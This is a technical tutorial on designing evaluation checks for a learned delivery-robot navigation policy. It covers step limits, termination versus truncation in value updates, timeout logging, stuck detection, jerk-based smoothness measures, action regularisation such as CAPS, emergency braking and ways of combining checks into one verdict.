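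In *Q-SpiRL*, Altrabulsi, Innan and colleagues (2026) train agents to cross a grid with fixed and moving obstacles. They treat collisions and boundary exits the same way, ending the episode with a large penalty for either. This is reasonable if leaving the grid is as bad as a crash, but otherwise it gives a cornered agent no reason to choose the safer of the two. The agent receives only four numbers, which describe the directions of the goal and the nearest obstacle, the angle between them, and the obstacle's motion. None of these gives the distance to the edge of the grid, so the agent can't detect the boundary before crossing it.

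Before choosing any penalties, the designer should list the outcomes from best to worst. For the delivery robot, touching the door frame at 0.1 m/s is better than falling down the stairs, and leaving the path for an empty lawn is better than touching a person. The designer can then work through a few forced choices, as above, and adjust the numbers until the reward puts the outcomes in the same order as the list.

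### Derive the step limit from the task

The fastest possible run takes the delivery robot 160 steps. Three times that is 480 steps, or 48 s, and the designer has to decide whether the extra 32 s is enough for everything a good run may involve. Speeding up from rest adds about a second. Driving to the wall by mistake and then going round it makes the route about 9.3 m long and adds less than 3 s. That leaves around 28 s for slow corners, a wider berth around the wall's tip and waiting for people to pass.

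The multiple also limits how inefficient a successful run can be. In 48 s, the robot can drive at most 24 m, three times the shortest path, so every successful run has an SPL of at least about one third. Without such a limit, a robot could succeed without navigating, by sweeping the floor until it passed over the goal. Sweeping all 80 m² in lanes 0.4 m wide would require driving about 200 m, which takes 4,000 steps. In 480 steps, the robot could sweep only 12% of the floor.

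Many tests give every episode the same step limit, usually 500 in the Habitat simulator. Yokoyama and colleagues also use 500. For the delivery robot's 8 m route, this is close to a limit of three times the fastest run, but the two rules give different limits for other routes.

| Shortest path | Fastest run | Fixed limit of 500 steps | Three times the fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 40 steps | 12.5 times the fastest run | 120 steps |
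| 8 m | 160 steps | 3.1 times | 480 steps |
| 20 m | 400 steps | 1.25 times | 1,200 steps |
| 30 m | 600 steps | too short to arrive | 1,800 steps |

A fixed step limit therefore makes long routes harder, because the robot has more chances to make mistakes and less time to correct them. On short routes, it gives the robot time to wander.

Scaled limits treat routes more evenly. Garg and colleagues allow three times the number of actions in a reference route. This works only if the reference and the robot use actions of the same size. If the reference covered 1 m per action and the robot 0.25 m, three times as many actions would take the robot only three quarters of the way. Very short routes also need a fixed allowance. On a 0.5 m route, three times the fastest run is 30 steps, and the delivery robot needs more than 20 of them to start and stop, even if it already faces the goal.

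Some tasks have no shortest path from which to calculate a step limit. The BEHAVIOR contest, in which simulated robots do household tasks, bases its limits on how long people took when they controlled the robot. BEHAVIOR's *eval*, the program that scored the 2025 contest, allowed twice the average human length. For 2026, the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* reduce this to 1.5 times. If people averaged 4 minutes on a task, the limit fell from 8 minutes to 6. A policy that needed 7 minutes would finish in time under the 2025 rule but not under the 2026 rule, so scores from the two years aren't directly comparable.

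### Convert steps to seconds and charge for thinking

A step has no fixed duration or distance. In 500 steps, a robot that moves 0.25 m per action can cover 125 m, while the delivery robot can cover 25 m. The limit should therefore be given in seconds, or in steps with the time between actions stated.

Simulated time also leaves out the time the policy needs to compute an action. Most simulators pause during this computation, so a large model that takes several seconds per action appears as fast as a small one.

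When each episode has its own connection to the policy, the BEHAVIOR Challenge evaluator gives the episode a time budget of one second per permitted step. It deducts the policy's response time and a share of the simulator's running time. The time for the policy's first response isn't deducted if the response arrives within 600 s, because the model may still be loading. Reconnecting after a dropped connection doesn't restart the budget.

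An episode's score is the fraction of goal conditions that hold at the end. An episode that only runs out of steps therefore keeps partial credit, but one that exceeds the time budget scores zero.

One second per step would generously allow the delivery robot 480 s of computing for a 48 s drive. The BEHAVIOR rule limits how long an evaluation can take, but the simulation still pauses until the policy responds, while people in a real room keep walking. If the delivery robot's policy takes 0.4 s to return an action, the robot travels 0.20 m at top speed on its old command. A realistic test should repeat the previous action every 0.1 s until a new one arrives and count each repeat as a step. A slow policy then uses up its steps and may also cause a collision.

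### Termination and truncation in the learner's update

An episode terminates when something in the task ends it, such as arrival or a crash, and is truncated when something outside the task ends it, usually a step limit. Both mark the end of a run in the test log, but they need to be treated differently during training because more reward could have followed a truncation but not a termination.

Many learners estimate the value of each state, v̂(s), which is the discounted reward that the policy can expect from there on. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the learner moves its estimate for s towards a target y:

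y = r, if the episode terminated

y = r + γ·v̂(s′), otherwise, including at a step limit

Bootstrapping means updating one estimate using another, here v̂(s′), the estimated value of the next state. After a crash, the robot can earn no more reward, so the target is just the last reward. A robot that ran out of time could have continued, so its target also includes the estimated value of the state it had reached.

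Suppose the delivery robot gets a bonus of 10 for arriving and no other reward. When it is 21 steps from the goal, the correct target is about 8.2. If the step limit is reached there and the learner treats it as an ending, the target is 0. The robot's position, speed and surroundings are the same in both cases, so the learned value is an average of the two targets. If one visit in five falls at the limit, that average is about 6.5.

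The error has the opposite sign when the reward consists of penalties. If a robot is stuck at the wall and loses 2.2 points per step for its distance to the goal, the true value of its state is −220. Treating the timeout as an ending gives a target of only −2.2, so being stuck looks much less bad than it is. This adds to the incentive to end an episode early.

### What Pardo and colleagues found

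Pardo and colleagues divide tasks into two groups. In the first, the deadline is part of the task, as in a game that lasts exactly five minutes. The episode really ends at the deadline, and the policy needs to observe how much time remains. In the second, the designer adds a time limit only to restart the robot in varied situations, and the learner should bootstrap when time runs out.

In one experiment, an agent moves on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, and an episode lasts only three steps. An agent that treated the limit as an ending but could not observe the time always headed for the nearer goal, even when it could not get there. An agent that treated the limit the same way but could observe the time stayed where it was if both goals were out of reach. A third agent bootstrapped at the limit, meaning it counted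 the estimated value of continuing from its last state. It learned to head for the goal worth 50 from everywhere, although no training episode was long enough to cross the grid.

Pardo and colleagues saw the same thing with the one-legged robot, which they trained with the PPO algorithm in episodes of only 200 steps. With bootstrapping at the step limit, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the policy trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard one.

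Mishandling the step limit also makes stored experience less reliable. Many algorithms keep past steps in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly. As the policy improves, it runs out of time in different places, so the old timeouts in the buffer become misleading. On a grid with a 200-step limit, learning became much worse as the buffer grew, but buffer size made almost no difference when the learner bootstrapped at the limit.

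A policy that can observe the remaining time can learn to move dangerously at the end of an episode, which is a disadvantage for machines that work near people. The one-legged robot earned reward for distance, and when it could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forwards just before the end. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The fall that followed did not reduce the robot's reward because the episode was over.

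Another of their examples shows how a deadline can make danger worthwhile. A car waits in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forwards one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forwards but a 10% chance of causing a crash. Only reaching the exit earns a reward. With 30 steps left, never overtaking gets the car to the exit in 99% of runs, while always overtaking ends in a crash in about two thirds. With nine steps left, never overtaking succeeds in 0.2% of runs and always overtaking in 13%. A policy that could observe the time learned to overtake when time was short. This solved the task correctly, but few people would want a delivery robot to drive this way.

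The delivery robot's limit keeps the test practical, since nobody is harmed if the parcel arrives after 50 s. Its learner should therefore treat the limit as a truncation, and its policy should not observe the clock. A run that takes longer than 48 s still fails the check, because the check applies to the run itself, while the learner predicts what would have happened next.

### What later work and current libraries do

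In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) repeated the comparison with a different algorithm, TD3, on simulated walking robots. Bootstrapping at the time limit again improved the results, most of all for a four-legged robot and for HalfCheetah, a running robot. HalfCheetah has no failure condition, so all its episodes end at the limit. Neither study tested a robot that drives to a goal, but the update rule is the same, and an untrained delivery robot will run out of time in many of its episodes.

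Mishandling the step limit does less harm when timeouts are rare. Altrabulsi and colleagues list their 300-step limit as a termination and penalise it, although their agent can't observe the time. Their best agent still succeeds in up to 99% of test runs. Crossing their largest grid, 40 by 40 cells, from corner to corner takes about 39 diagonal moves, so a competent agent almost never reaches the limit.

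Libraries now make it easier to distinguish termination from truncation. Gym, for years the standard interface between simulators and learning programs, used to report the end of an episode with a single "done" signal. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* explains that this signal did not show which of the two had occurred. Gym 0.26 and its successor, Gymnasium, return a separate signal for each, and Gymnasium marks a run that exceeds its step limit as truncated.

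The learning program still has to use the two signals correctly. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* shows how to combine them into the old "done" signal with one line of code, but a program that uses only the combined signal loses the distinction. According to Stable-Baselines3's *RL Algorithms*, that library's algorithms for learning from stored experience handle time limits properly unless the user turns this off. A GitHub user pointed out that the PPO program in another library, CleanRL, combined the two signals and so treated either one as an ending. That code may have changed since.

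A designer can test in a few minutes whether any library treats the step limit as an ending. The test task has one state, a reward of 1 at every step and a limit of 10 steps, and the designer trains on it with a discount factor of 0.99. The estimated value should approach 100. If it stays below 10, the library treats the limit as an ending.

Boundary exits need the same care. In Gymnasium, a simulator may also use the truncated signal when an agent goes out of bounds. This makes sense where the simulated map stops but the real street continues. If leaving the region is a failure, the signal is wrong, because the learner then adds the estimated value of a state outside the boundary. Training never continues from that state, so the estimate is a guess based on similar states inside. In the forced choice above, V would no longer be lost when the robot left the pavement, and the acceptable risk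 of hitting the person would fall from 68% to about 2%. The label therefore affects the policy more than the 10-point penalty does. For the stairs, the exit should count as a termination.

### Report timeouts separately from crashes

If a log records only success or failure, a policy that crashes in 20% of runs looks the same as one that runs out of time in 20%. The policy that times out is much safer and needs a different fix. UniROS's *Source code for realros.wrappers.time_limit_wrapper*, from a library for training robots, shows a simple way to distinguish timeouts from other failures. At the step limit, the program sets a "time_limit_reached" flag in addition to the truncated signal, and records a failure only if the task has not already reported a result.

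The order of the checks matters when two end conditions are met on the same step. If the delivery robot arrives on step 480, the step limit, it has both arrived and timed out. The log should record both, the check should count the arrival, and the learner should treat the step as a termination.

A timeout can also hide a crash. Suppose that at step 480 the delivery robot is driving towards the wall at top speed and its edge is 0.20 m from the wall. If the recording stops there, the log shows a timeout with no contact. The test should instead command the robot to brake, and should keep recording for the 1.2 s it takes to stop, so that the log includes the collision with the wall.

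The delivery robot's time check is therefore:

An episode passes the time check if the policy issues DONE within 480 steps of 0.1 s, including any step on which the robot repeats an old action because the policy has not returned a new one. If time runs out, a timeout is logged, the robot is commanded to stop, and logging continues until it is at rest. Any contact or boundary crossing while the robot is stopping still counts.

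### Add a check for being stuck

A robot that pushes against a wall for 40 s and one that searches the wrong half of the room both run out of time. A stuck check distinguishes these failures and, in training, saves the computing time the rest of the episode would take.

The rule needs care, because standing still is sometimes right. Garg and colleagues' eight-step rule also counts turns on the spot, so a robot that turns 30° at a time can't complete the 12 actions it needs to look all the way round. Their agent took a median of only nine actions per episode, so the limit of three times the reference route hardly mattered.

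The delivery robot takes ten actions per second, so eight steps would last less than a second. A rule in seconds is safer. The robot could count as stuck if its centre stays within a circle of radius 0.10 m for 10 s and no person is blocking its way. This gives the robot time to look around and let people pass.

A robot that drives in circles keeps moving, so this rule misses it. A second rule can flag a lack of progress, for example when a robot has not come at least 0.5 m closer to the goal in 20 s. This rule has to use shortest-path distance. On the correct route round the wall, the delivery robot drives about 2.6 m without getting any closer to the goal in a straight line than it has already been. A straight-line rule could flag a robot that is correctly driving this stretch slowly or waiting there for somebody.

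In a simulated test, flagging a stuck robot and letting it continue is better than ending the episode, since the robot may free itself. If a training program does end the episode, the learner should treat the ending as a truncation. Pardo and colleagues point out that bootstrapping is valid whenever something outside the task ends an episode early.

### Plot success against the limit

Any single limit is partly arbitrary, and two policies can change places when it changes. Suppose that two policies for the delivery robot have these success rates:

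| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 70% | 40% |
| 320 steps | 72% | 75% |
| 480 steps | 72% | 93% |
| 1,000 steps | 72% | 95% |

Policy A arrives quickly or not at all, so more time would not help it. Policy B is slower, perhaps because it waits for people, so a limit of 200 steps would make it look much worse and reward haste. With a limit of 4,000 steps, a third policy that merely searched the whole floor might beat both.

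The designer can plot the success rate at every step limit from a single set of runs. Each episode runs once with a long limit, and the designer records the step on which it succeeds, then counts how many episodes had succeeded by each earlier step. This works only if the policy can't observe the time, because a policy that can might drive differently under a shorter limit. If the curve is still rising at the chosen limit, the limit is cutting off runs that would have succeeded. If the curve flattens long before the limit, the designer can lower the limit.

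The collision rate belongs on the same plot. A run that stops at 200 steps has less time to hit something than one that continues to 1,000, so a shorter limit lowers the collision rate of a policy that wanders without changing how it drives.

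## Check how the policy moves

The earlier checks don't detect jerky movement. The delivery robot can arrive on time, touch nothing and stay inside the room, and still lurch the whole way. When it lurches, people nearby can't tell where it is going, the parcel slides about, and the motors wear out faster.

Suppose the robot's speed drops from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s and returns to 0.5 m/s in successive steps of 0.1 s. Its acceleration is then −2 m/s² in the first step and +2 m/s² in the second. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes:

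(2 − (−2)) m/s² ÷ 0.1 s = 40 m/s³

The robot follows the same path as before, so its path length and SPL stay the same, and it arrives only 0.04 s later. Even if its speed alternated between 0.5 and 0.3 m/s for the whole route, it would average 0.4 m/s and cover the 8 m in about 200 steps, well under the 480-step limit.

The reward may miss the problem too, as signed progress does. A heading that swings 5° to either side at every step lengthens the route from 8 m to only about 8.03 m, so rewards for progress or speed give the learner little reason to steer steadily. (Knox and colleagues noticed that rewards for self-driving cars also leave out whole attributes of good driving.)

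### Where jerky control comes from

With many rewards, abrupt commands are the best choice. Engineers call control that switches between two extremes bang-bang control, and Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why learned policies so often end up with it. They consider systems in which the effect of an action, such as a motor force, is proportional to its size. If the action a can range from −1 to 1, the best choice at each moment is the one that maximises

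b·a − c(a)

where b is the future benefit of one unit of action and c(a) is what the action costs. The answer depends on the form of the cost.

| Cost of the action | Best action |
|---|---|
| None | 1 if b is positive, −1 if b is negative |
| Absolute size of a | 1 if b is above 1, −1 if b is below −1, otherwise 0 |
| a² | b/2, or the nearer extreme if b/2 is out of range |

Without a penalty, the expression is linear in a, so its maximum is always at one end of the range. To cover a straight stretch as fast as possible, a robot that controls its acceleration should therefore accelerate fully and then brake fully. Only the squared penalty makes the action change gradually as b changes.

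Seyde and colleagues then trained policies that could choose only the two extremes for each motor. On simulated tasks such as walking and running, with four learning algorithms, these generally did about as well as policies that could choose anything in between. Many of the unrestricted policies also settled on the extremes. A high score on such tasks therefore doesn't show that a policy has learned fine control. The restricted policies handled noisy and delayed sensors about as well as the unrestricted ones. This may be because a heavy body responds slowly and smooths out sudden changes in force, but the motors still have to produce those changes.

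Sensor noise can cause jerky motion if the policy reacts strongly to small changes in its input. Suppose the delivery robot approaches a wall and its policy sets the speed, in metres per second, to twice the measured gap in metres. A 3 cm error in the reading changes the command by 0.06 m/s. If every reading has an independent error of about this size, the commands have a typical jerk of about 15 m/s³ from noise alone.

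A learned policy can oscillate even without noise. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained agents to follow a target value in a task with no noise or complicated physics. The best action was the gap between the current value and the target, but the agents learned to act almost like a switch and oscillated around the target.

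Simulators can encourage this by letting a robot reach any commanded speed instantly. The physical delivery robot can brake at 0.5 m/s² at most, so its speed can fall by no more than 0.05 m/s in one step. The drop to 0.3 m/s in the example could therefore happen only in simulation. If the robot can also accelerate at 0.5 m/s², the same commands would give a jerk of about 10 m/s³. The physical robot would also respond to commands differently from the one the policy trained on.

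The learning algorithm also affects how smoothly a policy moves. Vaglio and colleagues trained the same policy design on the same reward with three algorithms. The average angular jerk, the rate at which angular acceleration changes, was 6.8 rad/s³ with PPO, 11.0 with TQC and 24.3 with SAC. On a simulated pendulum, however, Mysore and colleagues had found SAC about as smooth as PPO and much smoother than two other algorithms. Designers therefore can't use the reward or an algorithm's reputation to predict how a policy will move.

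### Six measures of smoothness

If vₜ is the robot's speed at step t and Δt is the time between steps, the jerk along its path is

jₜ = (vₜ − 2vₜ₋₁ + vₜ₋₂) / Δt²

The table gives the most common measures for a run of n steps.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean jerk | (1/n) Σ abs(jₜ) |
| Peak jerk | largest abs(jₜ) |
| Change of action per step | (1/n) Σ ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ |
| Turn rate | steps with a turn ÷ all steps |
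| Log dimensionless jerk | −log₁₀((T⁵/P²) ∫ ‖j‖² dt) |
| Spectral arc length | −∫ √(1 + (dM/dΩ)²) dΩ, from 0 to a cut-off frequency |

**Mean jerk** is better for detecting a constant tremble, and **peak jerk** is better for detecting a single lurch. For example, a single dip in speed during an otherwise steady run of 160 steps produces jerks of −20, 40 and −20 m/s³. In absolute terms, the peak is 40 m/s³ but the mean is 0.5 m/s³. One faulty sensor reading can also produce a high peak. Neither measure includes turning, which needs a separate calculation from the turning rate.

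**Change of action** is calculated from the commands, so errors in tracking the robot don't affect it, but it doesn't measure how the robot's body responded. It also mixes units when one action is a speed and another is a turning rate, so each action should first be divided by its range.

**Turn rate** is simple but crude. Altrabulsi and colleagues count every step on which their agent doesn't go straight, so a 45° turn counts as much as a 90° turn, and a steady curve counts as much as zigzagging. For a robot that can steer by any amount, counting how often the direction of turning reverses is more useful.

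**Log dimensionless jerk** adjusts for the run's duration, T, and path length, P, so that runs of different sizes can be compared. Scores closer to zero are smoother, and a score one point lower means ten times as much adjusted squared jerk. Waiting lowers the score sharply because T is raised to the fifth power. If the delivery robot waits 10 s for somebody, and its run takes 26 s instead of 16 s, its score falls by about 1, not counting the jerk from stopping and starting.

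*StratMamba* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses this measure to compare four navigation policies that differ only in how they process past observations. The scores range from −8.18 to −8.48, so one such wait would change a score more than three times as much as the choice of policy. The paper reports a 1.8% improvement for its own design over a simpler version, but a percentage of a logarithm means little. The difference of 0.15 corresponds to roughly 30% less squared jerk.

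**Spectral arc length** splits the record of speed into oscillations of different frequencies and plots their strength (M) against their frequency (Ω), both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is the length of this curve with a minus sign. Trembling adds bumps that lengthen the curve, so scores closer to zero again mean smoother motion. The calculation divides the speed by its maximum, so the score depends on the pattern of the motion but not on how fast the robot moves. It also ignores steering, so a robot that twitches left and right at constant speed gets a perfect score.

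### How sampling and filtering change the result

The same dip in speed can give very different values of peak jerk.

| How the log records the dip | Peak jerk |
|---|---|
| Every 0.1 s | 40 m/s³ |
| Every 0.2 s, with a sample during the dip | 10 m/s³ |
| Every 0.2 s, with no sample during the dip | 0 |
| Every 0.01 s, in a simulator that changes speed instantly | 2,000 m/s³ |
| Every 0.1 s, after averaging each three successive speeds | 6.7 m/s³ |

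If the robot alternates between 0.5 and 0.3 m/s at every step, a log with one sample every 0.2 s shows a constant speed. The spectral measure also misses this 5 Hz alternation if the cut-off is 4 Hz.

On a physical robot, sampling faster makes calculated jerk noisier. If a tracking system has an independent error of 1 mm in each position, jerk calculated from positions recorded every 0.1 s has a typical error of 4.5 m/s³. Recording every 0.01 s raises the error to 4,500 m/s³, which makes the result useless without a filter. A filter removes real jerk along with noise, so the tester should choose it before the test, apply it to every policy and keep the raw log. Driving the robot at a constant speed shows how much jerk the measurement itself produces.

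Jerk values from different papers are therefore hard to compare. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026), a classical planner called DWA has an average angular jerk of 43 rad/s³. In Vaglio and colleagues' tests, DWA's figure is 1.5, the lowest of any method. The first study set no limit on the robot's acceleration, which may explain much of the gap, but the scenarios and time steps also differed.

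### Include the failed runs

Many studies average smoothness over successful runs only. On the largest grid tested by Altrabulsi and colleagues, a plain neural network had a turn rate of 0.06, compared with 0.26 for the best agent overall, but it reached the goal in only 77% of episodes, compared with 99%. They warn that the plain network seems to succeed mainly in the easier layouts, which require little turning.

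Wu and colleagues tested each policy with four lengths of observation history. One policy never reached the goal with the shortest history, so it has no smoothness score for that setting. Its average smoothness therefore covers only the other three settings, while its average success rate covers all four.

Across all runs, a policy can also move smoothly but have poor safety. The table shows four of the methods that Van Der Meer and colleagues tested in simulated crowds. The bounded network limits its commands near obstacles to prevent collisions.

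| Method | Success | Hits an obstacle | Runs out of time | Linear jerk (m/s³) | Angular jerk (rad/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 86.3% | 12.6% | 0.9% | 0.76 | 2.27 |
| Bounded network | 92.9% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 1.04 | 1.91 |
| JESSI-MT, a system that also detects people | 94.2% | 1.8% | 4.0% | 1.30 | 4.84 |
| DWA | 67.9% | 0.0% | 32.1% | 2.35 | 43.05 |

The plain network has the lowest linear jerk but hits an obstacle in about one run in eight. DWA never hits anything but has by far the highest angular jerk. A designer who looked only at jerk or only at collisions would choose a poor policy.

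A smoothness report should cover every episode and separately compare the policies on the episodes they all completed. It should also separate the jerk before a collision from the jerk of the impact. If the delivery robot hits the wall at top speed and stops within one step, the logged jerk is 50 m/s³, not much more than the 40 m/s³ from the harmless dip in speed.

### Penalise changes of action

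The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the action changes. If the penalty is proportional to the absolute change, speeding up from 0 to 0.5 m/s incurs the same total penalty in one step as in ten. If the penalty is the squared change multiplied by a weight w, the total is 0.25w for one jump and 0.025w for ten equal steps. Both penalties discourage the robot from going back and forth, but only the squared penalty also discourages sudden starts.

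Vaglio and colleagues penalize the absolute change in the robot's turning rate, which discourages zigzagging but doesn't encourage the robot to enter a turn gradually. They didn't train a version without the penalty, so its effect and any drawbacks are unknown. The penalty also ignores changes in speed, and the only jerk they report is angular, so harsh braking would affect neither the penalty nor the reported jerk.

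A policy penalized for changing its action also needs its previous action as an input. Otherwise identical observations can lead to different rewards, with nothing in the input to explain the difference. Seyde and colleagues included the previous action when they tested penalties on changes in action and on action size. The penalties made the commands of simulated walking robots smaller and smoother. But the robots became only slightly more robust to disturbances, and the four-legged one scored lower on the original task.

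A penalty on the size of the action can also stop a policy from learning. When Seyde and colleagues combined large penalties with rewards that the agent could find only by exploring, the ordinary policies learned to keep their actions small and never solved the tasks. The policies restricted to extreme actions solved them because they incurred the full penalty whatever they did. The delivery robot faces the same risk if its only other reward is behind the wall. A designer can reduce the risk by adding the penalty after the policy has learned to arrive.

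### Regularise the policy

Mysore and colleagues add the penalty to the training objective instead of the reward. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), maximises

J − λₜ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λₛ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

where J is the usual objective, π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and the two λ weights set the strength of each term. The first term compares the actions in successive states. The second compares the action in a state with the action in a slightly altered copy, s̄ₜ, made by adding random noise. It therefore teaches the policy to ignore small sensor errors. The learning algorithm can adjust the network to reduce both terms directly, without first having to learn how changes in action affect the return.

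CAPS made policies smoother on average in all 16 combinations of four simulated tasks and four algorithms. Reward fell on a pendulum task with three of the algorithms because the policies took longer to reach the target, but average reward rose on a four-legged walking task with all four.

The more demanding test used a physical drone that had to rotate at the speed a pilot commanded. The roughness score in the table is the average strength of oscillations in the motor commands, weighted toward higher frequencies. PID is a conventional feedback controller, and Neuroflight is an earlier learned controller trained with a reward carefully designed for smoothness.

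| Controller | Tracking error (degrees/s) | Current (A) | Roughness (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| CAPS, successive states only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| CAPS, altered states only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both terms | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% higher. Mysore and colleagues considered that error acceptable for flight. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the regularisation, because the CAPS policies also used a simpler reward. PID, a conventional controller, was the most accurate and drew about a third of Neuroflight's current.

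In the CAPS drone flights, the term for altered states gave smoother commands than the term for successive states, but nearly twice the tracking error. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the CAPS experiments as showing that the term for successive states matters more for smoothness, which the drone flights don't support as a general rule.

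Smoothness in simulation was also a poor predictor of smoothness in flight. The roughness of the full CAPS policies was 0.021 in simulation and 0.16 in flight, almost eight times as high. Policies trained with only the term for successive states were about twenty times as rough in flight as in simulation. A policy therefore needs a smoothness test on the physical robot, even if it moved perfectly in simulation.

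### Filters and rate limits

Instead of changing the policy, designers can smooth its commands with a filter, such as a moving average, but this can make control worse. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on a trained policy in their target-following task. Two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third made the policy lose control completely. A filter delays and alters the response to each command, so the policy has to control a system it wasn't trained on.

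Training with the filter in place can help, but the policy's inputs must also include enough of its history to predict what the filter will do next. In early tests without this history, the policy sometimes failed to learn at all. With the history included, Mysore and colleagues had some success on simple tasks but none on the drone.

A rate limit restricts how much a command can change in one step. If the delivery robot may change its speed by at most 0.025 m/s per step, commands that alternate between 0.5 and 0.3 m/s make its speed alternate between 0.5 and 0.475 m/s. The jerk falls from 40 to 5 m/s³, but the robot still trembles. The policy should train with the same limit and observe its current speed, for the same reason as with a filter.

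Giving commands less often may also help. Mysore and colleagues found that networks seemed more prone to jerky control when they could act much faster than the system could respond.

### Allow emergency braking

The rate limit of 0.025 m/s per step also limits braking to 0.25 m/s², half of what the delivery robot can do. Suppose somebody steps out and stands still 0.40 m in front of the robot while it drives at top speed. With full braking, the robot stops after 0.35 m. With the rate limit, it needs 0.60 m, so it hits the person at 0.32 m/s.

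A limit on jerk can have the same effect. If deceleration can increase no faster than 1 m/s³, the robot needs about 0.47 m to stop, even though it eventually brakes at full strength. If a check fails every hard stop, a policy that brakes too gently to avoid hitting people would score better than one that brakes hard and stops in time.

Penalties in the reward can also discourage a robot from getting out of the way. In Vaglio and colleagues' reward, a robot loses 1 point for going from driving straight to turning at full rate and back, and 3.5 points for a collision that counts as passive. With these penalties alone, the swerve is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of such a collision by more than 29 percentage points. A collision also loses the robot its reward for arriving, which lowers that threshold, but the designer should calculate by how much.

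Some evidence suggests that avoiding collisions makes motion less smooth. In Van Der Meer and colleagues' crowd experiments, the bounded network hit obstacles far less often than the plain one, but its linear jerk was 37% higher. The two networks also generated actions differently, so the limits near obstacles may not explain the whole difference.

The check therefore needs an exception for emergencies, with conditions strict enough that a policy can't race up to people and brake hard every time. If comfortable braking means 0.25 m/s², the robot's comfortable stopping distance at speed v is

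0.2v + v²/(2 × 0.25) = 0.2v + 2v²

The robot needs 0.60 m to stop comfortably from top speed and 0.24 m from 0.3 m/s. Hard braking counts as an emergency only if the obstacle first appeared in the robot's path, and within range of its sensors, when the gap was already shorter than this distance. If a person is walking towards the robot at 1.1 m/s, the distance at top speed grows by 2.4 m, because the person keeps approaching during the 2.2 s a comfortable stop takes. Braking hard for a wall that has been in view all along, or for something that isn't there, never counts as an emergency.

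A robot that sees a person in good time but brakes late should still brake as hard as it can. It fails the motion check, but the final verdict should rank safety above comfort, so this failure is far better than a collision. The log should also record every genuine emergency and where it happened.

The delivery robot's motion check is therefore:

An episode passes the motion check if, outside emergencies, the robot's acceleration stays within 0.25 m/s² and its jerk within 2.5 m/s³ in either direction, both calculated from its speed every 0.1 s. The robot may also reverse its turning direction at most once per second on average, ignoring turns slower than 0.1 rad/s. The check records the mean and peak jerk of every episode, including failures, up to the last step before any contact. These limits are starting values. Before training, the designer should adjust them by driving the robot past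 people with hand-written commands and asking those people what they find comfortable.

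## Combine the checks into one verdict

The delivery robot's runs go through six checks: arrival, collision, clearance, boundary, time and motion. To approve a policy or choose between two, the designer needs a rule that combines the six results into one verdict. Different rules can rank the same runs differently.

In the three runs below, the robot meets nobody, stays on the permitted floor and passes the motion check.

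| Run | Steps | Closest to the goal | Contact with the wall | Smallest clearance | Checks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 180 | 0.05 m | 5 steps | 0 m | collision, clearance |
| Slow | 400 | 0.12 m | none | 0.15 m | none |
| Late | 480 | 1.00 m | none | 0.30 m | arrival, time |

Four common rules rank them as follows.

| Rule | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | slow | fast and late both fail | |
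| Weighted sum, with 2 points off for a scrape | fast | slow | late |
| Priority order: safety, then arrival, then time | slow | late | fast |
| Highest score with at most 12 steps of contact | fast | slow | late |

### Require every check to pass

A single run should be approved only if it passes every check, because arriving early can't make up for hitting somebody. But a fast run that hits somebody and a run that only arrives late then get the same verdict, so the log should keep the six separate results next to it.

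The designer should combine the checks within each run before averaging over runs. If a policy passes the arrival check in 90% of runs and the collision check in 90%, the share of runs that pass both could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, and the designer can't work out the exact share from those two rates alone.

The combined pass rate also falls as the number of checks grows. If a policy passes each of six checks in 95% of runs, and the failures are independent, it passes all six in 74% of runs.

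### Add up the scores

Suppose a run gets 10 points for arriving and loses 0.02 for each step and 2 for a scrape. The fast run scores 10 − 3.6 − 2 = 4.4, the slow run 10 − 8 = 2, and the late run −9.6. A scrape loses as many points as 100 steps, so scraping the wall raises the score whenever it saves more than 10 s.

If the penalty for a scrape is above 4.4, the slow run ranks first. Above 16, the late run also overtakes the fast one. The same formula can produce three rankings, depending on the penalty. A reader who sees only the total can't tell whether a policy lost points by driving slowly or by hitting things.

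A weighted sum is still useful for training, since the learner needs a single number. It is acceptable as a verdict only for quantities the designer would trade against each other, such as time and energy.

### Put the checks in order

A lexicographic order ranks runs by the most important check and uses the next check only to break ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that train policies this way. The learner maximises one reward, then maximises a second without reducing the first, and so on. The paper also uses the method to impose safety constraints.

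A priority order works badly with continuous measurements because, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out, a tiny gain in the first objective outweighs any gain in the second. If clearance comes first and the log records it in millimetres, a robot that stays at the start ranks above any robot that makes a delivery with 1 mm less clearance. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that some earlier training methods based on priority orders had practical faults, such as never reaching the goal.

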